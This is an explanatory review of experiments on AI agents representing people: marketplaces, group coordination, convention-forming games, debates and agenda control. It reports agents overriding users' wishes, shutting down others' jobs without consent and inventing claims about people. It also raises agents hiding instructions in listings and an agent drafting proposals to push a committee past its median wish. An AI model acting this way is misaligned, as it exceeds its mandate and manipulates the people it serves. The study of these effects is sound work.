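The 69 people took part in four such markets at once, with the same goods and instructions in each. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In Runs B and C, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and otherwise used Opus. Only Run A was real, and participants did not know this until they had answered a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

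Comparing Opus users with Haiku users in a single market would have been risky. With only 69 people, chance could easily have given Opus to those with the most desirable things to sell. Running the markets in parallel let Anthropic compare the same item across runs instead. Its statistical model of prices amounts to

price = usual price of the item + effect of the run + s × (1 if the seller's agent is Opus) + b × (1 if the buyer's agent is Opus) + chance

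where s and b are the effects of having Opus on each side. One seller's broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it, to the same buyer. Subtracting one price from the other removes the item's usual price, along with everything behind it, such as the bike's condition and how much people in the office wanted one. The remaining $27 comes from the models, any difference between the runs, and chance. A single bike could have been luck, but chance tends to cancel out over many items.

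The number of deals can be compared in the same way. Each person had the same belongings, wish list and instructions in Run B and Run C, so these don't explain a difference between their two totals. Only people whose model changed between the runs provide evidence of the model's effect. Because models were assigned at random, there is no reason to expect that people mostly got Opus in their luckier run.

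| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These effects are large for such a small market. The four runs produced 782 deals in all, so the average person was the buyer or seller in about 5.7 deals per run, and two more deals is a considerable increase. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. The estimates imply that the same item would sell for $5.13 more with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than with a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer, a difference of about a quarter of the mean price.

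Raw averages exaggerate the effect of the buyer's agent. Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, while deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the statistical model's estimate of $2.45, and much of the difference probably comes from which items those pairs happened to trade.

Even the comparison of identical items has a weakness, because only items that sold have a price. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, as Anthropic acknowledges, some of the extra $2.68 could come from finding those buyers rather than from how the agents bargained. This distinction may not matter much to the person selling the bike.

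Opus and Haiku agents also competed for the same goods, so when an Opus agent bought something first, its user gained a deal that a Haiku user might otherwise have had. Giving everyone Opus would therefore not give everyone two more deals. Run A, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of 199 in the other three runs. The evidence for the extra deals comes from only two mixed markets, and deals within a market are not independent of each other.

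None of the markets had people trading for themselves. The experiment compares one delegate with another, so it can't show what the employees gained or lost by delegating.

### Whether people can tell

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they were at a disadvantage.

After the trading, participants saw what they had bought and sold in all four runs. Sixty-one of the 69 ranked the four bundles, and 52 finished the survey. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had used Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked it lower. If the model had no effect on rankings, a split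 at least this uneven would happen about 35% of the time.

But 28 people are too few for a firm conclusion. Only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant at the 5% level. Even if 70% of people truly preferred what Opus got them, a sample of this size would fall short of significance nearly half the time. The result is compatible with people not noticing a difference, or with a fairly strong preference for Opus.

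The fairness averages may also hide unfair deals. If the ends of the scale meant that a deal favored the buyer or the seller, someone whose agent overpaid for purchases and undercharged for sales would give ratings on both sides of 4, which would average out to a fair-looking score. Researchers can avoid this by asking how fair each deal was to the participant.

People's rankings of the bundles also depend on which items they like, not only on whether they notice a bad deal. A person might see that Haiku had paid too much and still prefer its bundle because it included a better lamp. A more direct test would show people two sets of deals, offer a reward for identifying the stronger agent, and check whether they choose correctly more than half the time. Participants in Project Deal could compare four outcomes, but someone who sends an agent into a real market sees only one and so has less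 chance of spotting a bad deal.

### What instructions can change

If people can steer their agents, different instructions should produce different results. Some Project Deal participants asked for friendly negotiation, while others wanted their agents to start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers' items were not significantly more likely to sell. The ones that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once the analysis accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which is also consistent with no effect.

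People's instructions could change how their agents talked, but didn't noticeably change what people got. One employee, Rowan, asked his agent to talk like an "exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and it did so throughout its listings, offers and a long negotiation over a bicycle.

This comparison is less reliable than the one between models. Each person gave the same instructions in all four runs, so there is no way to compare the same person's results under aggressive and friendly instructions. People who ask for hard bargaining may also own more expensive things. An asking price is also an instruction, and naming a higher one might have raised the sale price even though a tough manner did not, but more valuable goods would produce the same pattern. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

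Project Swap came closer to a proper test. After the live trading, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which would be impossible with human traders. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

How two influences rank depends on how much each one varied. Two models of similar ability might differ less in their effects than two well-chosen prompts, and an instruction never to sell would outweigh any difference between models. The finding applies to the models and instructions that Anthropic tried.

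Instructions about what an agent must do can matter much more than instructions about its manner. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a fully booked clinic that urgent patients contact during a morning. Each caller had an agent, and fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment and rebooking the patient who had held it. Agents often put the urgent patient on a waiting list, offered self-care advice or booked a later day instead.

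The researchers then told every agent not to pass urgent patients off in this way, to act on relevant facts even when another caller supplied them, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Claude Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. But the researchers chose these instructions after studying how the agents failed. An ordinary user, who sees only that no appointment was booked, would struggle to write them.

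### One agent per person or one for everyone

The users in *Worse Together* are scripted requests, not real people, and the researchers created its 77 scenarios with the help of language models. The paper measures how well agents carry out stated wishes, so any conclusion about real people's influence is an inference. It is useful here because, unlike either of Anthropic's markets, it tests whether people are better served by an agent each or by one agent that acts for everybody.

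In every scenario, users' requests competed for something limited, such as computing time, appointments or a shared food budget. A single coordinator received all the requests, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four environments were:

| What the users shared | What the score measures | One coordinator | One agent per user |
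|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as % of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as % of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

The fourth environment tests preference fidelity most directly. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 users sent assistants to arrange a joint food order, restaurant table or trip, and one user made an explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more than an equal share. A coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as a team of separate agents.

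Part of the problem was that requests often arrived too late. In 94% to 99% of cases, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order. But it was in the text that agent was working from in only 47% to 67% of cases, because agents often placed the order before reading their messages. Teams honoured only 56% to 68% of requests that arrived in time, and 19% to 36% of those that did not.

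Paliskara and colleagues re-ran failed team sessions with software that blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this fix, 73% of the failed Opus 5 sessions succeeded. But 45.5% succeeded when re-run without it, so the fix accounts for about 28 percentage points of the 73%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% with the fix and 30% without it.

In 65% to 77% of team sessions, depending on the model, at least one agent also made a change that went against the user's request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. In more than half of the sessions with Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Claude Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, including in its own sessions, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. The users in these sessions were scripted, but an agent representing a real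 person in Project Deal also made up details about moving into a new home while arranging for that person to spend a day with a colleague's dog.

Results can improve for the group while getting worse for individual users. In the computing environment, agents running on GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per session. Sessions with this interference usually scored higher than sessions of the same scenario without it. A researcher who recorded only the total score would count the interference as good coordination, even though the affected users would probably object to it.

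The Jain index shows how evenly a total is spread. If x is what each of n users achieved, as a fraction of what they asked for,

Jain index = (sum of x)² ÷ (n × sum of x²)

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when everyone does equally well and 1/n when one of n users gets everything. Four users who achieve 80%, 80%, 40% and 40% score 2.4² ÷ (4 × 1.6) = 0.90. Paliskara and colleagues found that Opus 5 agents, which never shut down another user's job without consent, also spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. A market like Project Deal could report the same index for its human participants by measuring each person's gains against what they could have earned.

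### Who gains from a better agent

When an Opus agent sold something for $2.68 more, another employee paid the extra $2.68. Differences in agent quality therefore move money from some people to others, but the employees together still owned all the goods and money. The closest thing to an exception was a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, which one agent bought because its user had told it to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself.

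The gap could still matter a great deal. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets of agents could worsen inequality, and Anthropic asks whether better agents will compound the advantages that some people already have. If the best agents cost more, richer people could buy better terms in every later transaction. Poorer people would then lose influence, even though the human share would stay the same.

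Anthropic's two markets give little indication of how large such a gap might become. The participants worked for the company that made their agents, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. One asked to come across as "nice and not a haggler" because the other traders were colleagues. Most of the goods were cheap things their owners wanted to clear out. In a less friendly market, a company's agent might trick a shopper's agent into revealing the most she would pay, or hide instructions in a listing. A weak agent could then cost her much more than $2 or $3.

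Every agent in both markets also ran on a Claude model, and the two models used in Project Deal are now old. Agents from other developers may have more basic problems. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that the payments company Visa tested several shopping agents, which failed nearly half the time. Many shoppers may care more about whether the agent does the job properly than about a few dollars on the price.

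People could lose influence to agents in a way these measures would miss. Baronchelli (2026) argues in *Who governs the swarm?* that agents bargaining for people will help to set prices and establish conventions, and that the people who authorised the deals may have no say in the rules that emerge from them. Each person could be well represented in every deal even as the market's conventions stopped depending on what any of them wanted. Detecting this would require running an experiment long enough for conventions to form, then changing what the people want and checking whether the conventions change too.

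## Measuring whose words and ideas a mixed group adopts

Conventions can also form within an hour, in groups small enough for researchers to record every message. Suppose the agents on the budget committee always call the playground "recreational infrastructure". If residents pick up the phrase and start treating the playground as a maintenance cost, the agents have influenced the committee without winning a vote. A transcript shows who used the phrase first and who used it later, but not whether the residents would have started using it without the agents.

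### One shape and 24 players

The shape-description game run by Chen and colleagues is the most direct attempt to trace this kind of influence. Each group of 24 players played 40 rounds. In each round, players were randomly paired, and each wrote one English sentence describing the shape, a tangram (a figure made of flat geometric pieces). Partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the two were. The score determined the human players' pay. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can process images. Players knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents were in the group.

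The similarity score relies on embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists:

cosine similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of first list × length of second list)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical lists score 1. Chen and colleagues measure a group's agreement by the average similarity across all 276 pairs of players in the final round.

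Agreement was 0.695 in the all-human group. It was 8.0% higher with three agents, 23.1% lower with eight and 14.5% lower with twelve, but reached 0.725 with eighteen. The researchers conclude that a few agents help people agree on human wording, a moderate number disrupts the group, and a large majority restores agreement around the agents' wording.

Part of this pattern could arise even if people and agents ignored each other. The average includes pairs of agents, and agents that share a model write alike from the first round. With 18 agents, 153 of the 276 pairs consist of two agents and only 15 consist of two people. Suppose similarity is always 0.9 between two agents, 0.7 between two people and 0.4 between a person and an agent. The average then falls and recovers simply because the mix of pairs changes:

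| Agents | People | Agreement observed | Agreement in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 | 0.69 |

The example reproduces the dip and the recovery but not the rise with three agents. Reporting agreement among the people alone would show whether the agents helped or hindered them.

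There is better evidence that people and agents struggle to settle on shared wording. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had one player describe a tangram so that a partner could pick it out of ten. Over five blocks, pairs of people raised their accuracy from 81% to 93% and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56% to 99% but still used 56 words per description. When a person was paired with GPT-5, accuracy rose only from 54% to about 70%.

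People mostly used analogies, while GPT-5 relied much more on geometry. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to write short analogies, descriptions in mixed pairs became as short as those between people, but accuracy remained lower and partners reused fewer of each other's words. The two experiments had 109 and 142 participants in separate pairs, so the result does not depend on one group.

### Who moved towards whom

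Chen and colleagues also measured how far each player moved towards the other side's starting point, which is the average embedding of that side's descriptions in round 1:

movement = distance from that point in round 1 − distance in round 40

where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. With three agents in the group, the agents moved further on average (0.822, against 0.575 for people), but three agents are too few to establish a difference. In the other mixed groups, people moved further. If one picks a person and an agent at random, the person had moved further 81% of the time with eight agents, 90% with twelve and 95% with eighteen. (These percentages follow from the published test statistics.)

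People may have moved further partly because they started further away. Each person's first description contains odd details that make it less similar to everything else, and averaging the people's descriptions smooths those details out. So an agent tends to start closer to the people's average than a person does to the agents' average. People might also drop their odd details over 40 rounds without agents, which would bring them closer to the agents' average. Measuring how far the all-human group moved towards the agents' average would provide a baseline.

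The wording of the final descriptions is stronger evidence that people changed. A language model rated how much each description from the last five rounds used real-world analogies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.802 in the group with three agents and 0.050 in the group with eighteen. Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the first group, and "triangle" and "square" in the second. The six people in the second group wrote a quarter of its descriptions, so their average was at most 0.20, even if every agent scored zero. Unless they disliked analogies from the start, they adopted the agents' way of describing the shape.

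They had good reason to, because their pay depended on matching their partners and they could expect to meet an agent in 78% of rounds. Eighteen people trained to use geometric terms might have had the same effect. Agents that share a vocabulary, like agents that vote as a bloc, are powerful partly because there are many of them and they behave alike. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026) similarly found that a united AI majority changed people's opinions fastest in informative tasks, while a persistent AI minority sometimes caused slower but deeper changes.

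Some participants may also have followed the agents because they thought the agents wrote better English. Chen and colleagues recruited at Chinese universities, so most participants were probably writing in a second language. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) cites experiments in which language learners matched their wording to native speakers more than to other learners.

Removing the agents would show whether people had adopted the new wording or were only accommodating their partners. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people keep strategies that machines discovered. According to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), three trained agents in the first generation of players introduced a strategy that only 1 in 600 people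 found alone, and it survived through four later generations made up entirely of people. That strategy worked better, so lasting adoption is not necessarily a loss.

Influence can also run mainly from people to agents. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players took turns guessing a hidden word and saw the best guess so far. When people and Gemini agents shared a game, the agents did much better than in agent-only games, while people scored about the same as in all-human games. But the agents did worst when they played alone, so they had more room to improve.

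### Whose words and whose concepts

Chen and colleagues traced the final vocabulary back to its origins. They took every word that appeared in each of the last five rounds, leaving out common words such as "the", and found the round in which it first appeared. Then they counted how often agents and people used it in that round and the next two. Each word's score is

agents' score = (agent uses ÷ agent seat share) ÷ (agent uses ÷ agent seat share + human uses ÷ human seat share)

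The overall figure is the average of these scores, with more weight on words that players used often in the last five rounds.

With eight agents, the overall score was 60.7%. The formula adjusts for each side's share of the seats, and the supplement confirms that 50% means neither side contributed more than its numbers would suggest. The main text, however, describes the score as the agents' share of the final words and compares it with their 33.3% of the seats. If eight agents together use "triangle" ten times and sixteen people together also use it ten times, the agents supply half the uses but score 30 ÷ (30 + 15), or 67%.

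A score of 60.7% means that one agent contributed about as much as 1.5 people, since 60.7 ÷ 39.3 = 1.54. There were half as many agents as people, so the agents' raw share was about 44%. The parity ratio for these groups is therefore about 0.85, not the 0.59 given earlier, which was calculated as if 60.7% were the raw share.

The researchers scored concepts in the same way. Software broke each description into objects, attributes and relations, then grouped similar descriptions into clusters, each of which counts as one concept. They also divided the concept score by the word score, after adding 0.01 to both to avoid dividing by zero. A ratio above 1 means that agents contributed more to concepts than to words. It was 0.599 with eight agents, 1.24 with twelve and 1.27 with eighteen. These ratios allow the missing scores to be worked out:

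| Agents' contribution | Agents' adjusted score | One agent counts for | People's raw share | Human parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, 8 agents | 61% | 1.5 people | 56% | 0.85 |
| Concepts, 8 agents | 36% | 0.6 people | 78% | 1.17 |
| Words, 18 agents | 79% | 3.7 people | 8% | 0.33 |
| Concepts, 18 agents | 100% | No finite figure | 0% | 0 |

The raw shares are approximate because the conversion treats an average over many words as if it were the score of a single word. Still, the correction changes the interpretation of the group with eight agents, where the agents contributed somewhat more than their share of the words and clearly less than their share of the concepts. With eighteen agents, people contributed almost nothing that lasted.

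Even the corrected figures measure where words came from, not whether people adopted them. A word can count as part of the final vocabulary even if no person uses it, as long as at least one agent does in each of the last five rounds. In the group with eight agents, where agreement was lowest, some of the agents' credit could come from agents repeating their own words. The earlier *Comparison of Lexical Alignment with a Teachable Robot* (2022) used a stricter rule, crediting a speaker with starting a shared expression only if the partner later used it too.

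Long descriptions also earn more credit, because the formula adjusts for the number of agents but not for how much each one writes. For the concept score, the researchers tuned the clustering separately for each condition and allowed it to leave up to 65% of descriptions outside any cluster. A score of 100% could therefore be based on only a few concepts.

Agents may also get credit for words that people would have used anyway, such as "triangle" for a tangram that contains triangles. *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2024) addressed this problem by combining the words of people who had described the same objects but had never spoken to each other. These artificial pairs shared expressions in 14% of utterances, compared with 34% in real conversations. The objects alone don't explain the difference of about 20 percentage points. A version for mixed groups would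 count only words that people use at the end, then subtract the share that also appears in all-human groups.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), players repeatedly rewrote a story about a man called John, his keys and his cat. Those words lasted to the end only in the all-human network. In the agent-only network, "celestial" and similar words became dominant, while people in the mixed network wrote something in between. The paper describes the mixed network as half human, but its counts imply that people wrote only 254 of the 625 stories, or 41%. A parity ratio based on 50% would therefore understate people's influence.

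### When similarity misleads

Embedding scores can change for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that longer texts tend to score as more similar. If agents write longer descriptions than people do, two agents may appear to agree more than two people only because of length. Chen and colleagues used the same embedding model to set people's pay, so any such bias would also have paid people more for writing longer descriptions.

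*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) recommends reporting text lengths, comparing texts of equal length and checking the result with a second measure. Jones and colleagues used a simple alternative, the number of words two descriptions share divided by the total number of distinct words across the two. "Kneeling rabbit" and "rabbit facing left" share one word out of four, which gives 0.25. "Rabbit" and "hare" score 0 under this measure, so it works best alongside embeddings.

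A person's ideas can also resemble the final result without having influenced it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), agents represented different personas in a discussion about dividing a budget. The researchers measured a persona's influence as the similarity between the budget it wanted beforehand and the group's final budget. Personas scored higher when their agents sent longer messages or spoke later. But a persona with typical preferences would score well even if its agent never spoke. Replaying the discussion without that agent would avoid this problem.

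Chen and colleagues measured adoption by checking whether a player's new sentence was closer to the partner's than the player's previous sentence had been. As printed, the formula uses the partner's sentence from the same round, which the player had not yet seen, so a positive score could mean only that the whole group was converging. The formula may contain a misprint, but the study's analysis of influence between individual players has the same problem. That analysis found no significant difference between people and agents overall, which is weak evidence that they were equally influential.

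In longer studies, people may match an agent's language too early for gradual influence to be the cause. *Out of sync* (2026) followed students who worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. The students matched their language to the agent's assigned role from the first session, and the matching did not increase. Comparing only the last week with a group that had no agents might have made this immediate adjustment look like slow assimilation.

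### Changing how the agents behave

Chen and colleagues tested three other kinds of agent, always with eight agents and sixteen people. Prompts encouraged the first kind to reuse their partners' wording and the second to keep their own. The third kind ran on a smaller model from the same family.

| Agents | Agreement | Concept score ÷ word score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| Accommodating | No significant change | 0.342 |
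| Persistent | 9.6% lower | 1.304 |
| Smaller model | 0.725 | 0.462 |

The persistent agents seem to have traded agreement for influence over concepts. That is plausible, but the ratio of concept score to word score would also rise if their contribution to words fell. Word and concept scores of 30% and 39% would give a ratio of about 1.3 even though both are below parity, so the two scores should appear separately. The smaller model was less consistent from round to round, and the researchers think this left people freer to converge among themselves.

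All these comparisons have a serious statistical weakness. The study recruited 127 people for eight conditions, and the people and agents in each condition add up to exactly one group of 24, so each condition had only one group. The tests nevertheless treat players, or even individual descriptions, as independent. For example, the comparison of analogies uses 120 descriptions from each of two groups, five from each of the 24 players.

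Players who have spent 40 rounds trying to match one another are far from independent, so the design effect could be very large. One all-human group might settle on "rabbit" in the first few rounds while another remains split between "rabbit" and "kneeling man". With only one group per condition, we can't separate the effect of the agents from chance differences like this. We therefore can't infer from the low p-values that new groups would differ in the same way as these did.

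The published agreement formula may add to the false precision. It subtracts each player's average similarity over the 40 rounds and adds back the average for the whole group. These adjustments cancel out in the group's total, so agreement stays the same, but they reduce the variation between players. Tests on the adjusted values would then make the differences look more certain than they are.

The fall in agreement at moderate proportions has somewhat more support than the other changes, because it appeared in the group with twelve agents and in all three groups with eight agents on the larger model. The rise with three agents and the recovery with eighteen each rest on one group. Repeating every condition with several new groups would be the most useful next step.

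### Whether people agreed with the result

After the game, people rated how much they agreed with their group's final description. They agreed less in the group with 18 agents than in the group with three (p = 0.004). They also tended to say more often that AI had led the group with 18 agents, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). The ratings help to separate convergence from approval, because the two groups converged to a similar degree but people approved less of the result in the group with 18 agents. However, only six people rated that group.

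The questionnaire also showed each person nine of their earlier exchanges and asked whether the partner was human or AI, and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In groups with up to 12 agents, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. With 18 agents, they were more willing. In a model of all 495 ratings, willingness was 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when people believed the partner was an AI, and people preferred descriptions closer to the group's average.

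Chen and colleagues interpret this as resistance to AI that gives way to pressure to conform. But people may have identified partners as AI because their descriptions were geometric, and may have disliked geometric descriptions regardless of who wrote them. Randomly labelling the same descriptions as human or AI would separate the two explanations. The 495 ratings also came from just 55 people.

### Whose minds changed in the debate games

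Opinions are easier to attribute than words because players can state what they believe before and after each conversation. Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans*, ran preregistered games in which six players debated which of four diets best balanced nutrition and concern for the climate. Ten games had six people, ten had six agents and seventeen had three of each. Players held private text conversations for an hour. They earned one point for each player they persuaded and three points for ending the game with the most popular opinion.

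The agents used GPT-4 and Llama 2, and people did not know that agents might be playing. After each completed conversation, both players reported their opinion and confidence. People changed far more of the agents' minds than agents changed of theirs:

| Whose opinion, and after what conversation | Changed |
|---|---|
| Person, after talking to a person in an all-human game | 32 of 250 (13%) |
| Person, after talking to a person in a mixed game | 7 of 45 (16%) |
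| Person, after talking to an agent | 4 of 134 (3%) |
| Agent, after talking to a person | 43 of 134 (32%) |
| Agent, after talking to an agent in a mixed game | 38 of 148 (26%) |

In conversations between a person and an agent, agents made 43 of the 47 changes of opinion. If each change counts as a success for the other player, people had 91% of the successes. Both sides had the same number of opportunities, so the parity ratio is about 1.8. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that the odds of a person changing their mind were about a sixth as high after talking to an agent as after talking to another person, with a plausible range from about 1/25 to a half.

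This does not show that people argued better, because the agents' prompts described how easily they should yield. Some prompts told agents to change their opinion in response to logical arguments or to join a majority. A researcher could shift the human share in either direction by rewriting the prompts. How rarely people changed their minds is more informative, because no prompt controlled them.

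Who started the conversation could also have affected the result. *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024), a version of the study with a detailed supplement, reports that in all-human games, 7% of those who started a conversation changed their minds, compared with 18% of those they invited. People started 92 of the 134 conversations with agents, but this does not explain people's resistance to the agents, because none of the 42 people an agent invited changed their mind either.

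Agents still earned more points overall, so using points to measure influence over people would have led to the wrong conclusion. Agents may have earned more because they persuaded one another. In mixed games, 38 of the 42 opinions that changed after a conversation with an agent belonged to other agents. The bonus for joining the majority made little difference, since 21 of 30 people and 19 of 30 agents ended with the most popular opinion in the ten mixed games with every seat filled.

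The supplement also gives each agent a persuasiveness score. An agent got three points for converting its partner. If it didn't convert its partner, it got one point for each step by which the partner's confidence fell. Dividing the average by three gives a percentage, which ranged from 0% to 71% across nine combinations of personality and writing style. The average across all agents is about 1.4 points per conversation, but the 42 changes of opinion account for less than 0.5 points. Falls in confidence seem unlikely to account for the rest, so the scores may cover only some conversations, and the raw counts are safer to use.

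People's impressions matched those counts. When asked, they named 24 people and 18 agents as most convincing, and 11 people and 31 agents as least convincing. Random choices in a full mixed game would have picked agents 60% of the time, because each person could choose from two other people and three agents.

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now old, and newer models are more persuasive. De Wynter and Yuan found in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* that models can sway both their opponents and the audience in informal debates. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 debates against experienced human debaters. Independent raters chose the winners, so the win rate measures how well the model argued, not how many of its opponents changed their minds.

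## Measuring control of the agenda in group decisions

An agent that controls what a group votes on can determine what the group decides without changing anyone's mind. Suppose residents hold all nine seats on the budget committee and an agent drafts the proposals. The committee must decide how much of its $90,000 to spend on the playground. The median resident would choose $50,000, while four colleagues want to spend less and four want to spend more. If the proposal fails, last year's figure of $20,000 stands. The agent's instructions are to get the whole $90,000 for the playground.

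The agent can propose $79,000 and win. If residents prefer whichever figure is closer to their own, the median resident, who wants $50,000, will choose $79,000 over $20,000 because it is $29,000 away rather than $30,000. The four who want to spend more will agree, so the proposal gets at least five votes. People cast every vote and choose the option they prefer, but the committee spends $29,000 more than its median member wants. Voting-power indices can't detect this because they take the options on the ballot as given.

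### The agenda-setter model

The example follows a model that Romer and Rosenthal set out in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). If m is the median voter's favourite figure, s is the fall-back and a is the figure the proposer wants, with a above m, then

approved spending = the smaller of a and 2m − s, when s is below m

When s is already at or above m, no higher figure can win a majority, so the fall-back stands. With m at $50,000 and a at $90,000, the results are:

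| Spending if the proposal fails | Most the agent can get approved |
|---|---|
| $0 | $90,000 |
| $20,000 | Almost $80,000 |
| $40,000 | Almost $60,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 |

The proposer can extract more when the fall-back is worse. Romer and Rosenthal warned that rules which reset public budgets to zero to cut waste might therefore raise spending. They suggested testing the model on school budgets in Oregon, where voters had to approve local taxes. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal later studied those budgets in *The twilight of the setter?*, using a change in the law that raised the fall-back. Before 1987, it was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending, which sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative.

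The model assumes that the proposer knows what voters want and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone votes, nobody forms a coalition, and the proposer can't change the fall-back. Each voter has one favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The example also assumes that $10,000 too much is as bad as $10,000 too little. Without that symmetry, the proposer may need the support of someone other than the median voter. Romer and Rosenthal describe three voters deciding whether to replace a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred a cheaper one.

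The proposer's power also depends on keeping alternatives off the ballot. If residents can amend the proposal, one of them can move to replace $79,000 with $50,000, and the median resident and the four who want to spend less will support the change. No other figure can beat $50,000 in a direct vote. But an agent that chairs the meeting could prevent this without changing the written rules, by calling the vote before anyone has drafted an amendment.

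A proposer who can make several offers in a row may do better still. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, study a proposer who puts each new option against the winner of the last vote, until a fixed deadline. This gains the agent nothing in the playground example, where there is only one figure to set. It can matter a great deal when the options differ in more than one way. Suppose three residents and an agent rank four uses for a site that is now a car park (the rankings are those in Ali and colleagues' own example, with the options renamed):

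| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Car park | Library | Playground | Garden |
| Resident 2 | Playground | Garden | Car park | Library |
| Resident 3 | Garden | Car park | Library | Playground |
| Agent | Library | Playground | Garden | Car park |

The agent first proposes the garden, which beats the car park by two votes to one. It then proposes the playground, which beats the garden, and finally the library, which beats the playground. The site becomes a library, although all three residents would rather have kept the car park.

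The residents can't avoid this outcome by thinking ahead. If they reject the garden, the agent still has two proposals left, which is enough to get the playground chosen. Residents 1 and 3 prefer the library to the playground, so they vote for the garden even though they know it leads to the library.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the proposer always gets its favourite outcome if every other outcome has an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. Dividing money among members meets this condition, and under majority rule three rounds are enough. The deadline is essential, because a proposer has much less power if the group can reopen the question indefinitely. According to *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024), when voters know something the proposer does not, being able to revise a rejected proposal can help or harm the proposer.

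Human proposers have had mixed success. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda appears to be enough to control the decision. In the experiments in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983), people with sole control of the agenda had to bargain with the voters and could not impose their favourite option. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy let a chair choose the order of votes. Chairs manipulated the order in their own favour, and members punished them only weakly, since chairs returned favours more often than other members did. Giving an agent the same powers would show whether people are quicker to resist a machine than a person.

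When the experimenter has told the agent what to aim for, its power over the outcome is easy to express:

agenda power = (outcome − median voter's favourite) ÷ (proposer's favourite − median voter's favourite)

At $79,000 this is 29 ÷ 40, or 73%, while humans cast 100% of the votes. Most agents that help groups have no stated favourite, so researchers have to look at how the discussion went.

### What to record and how to code it

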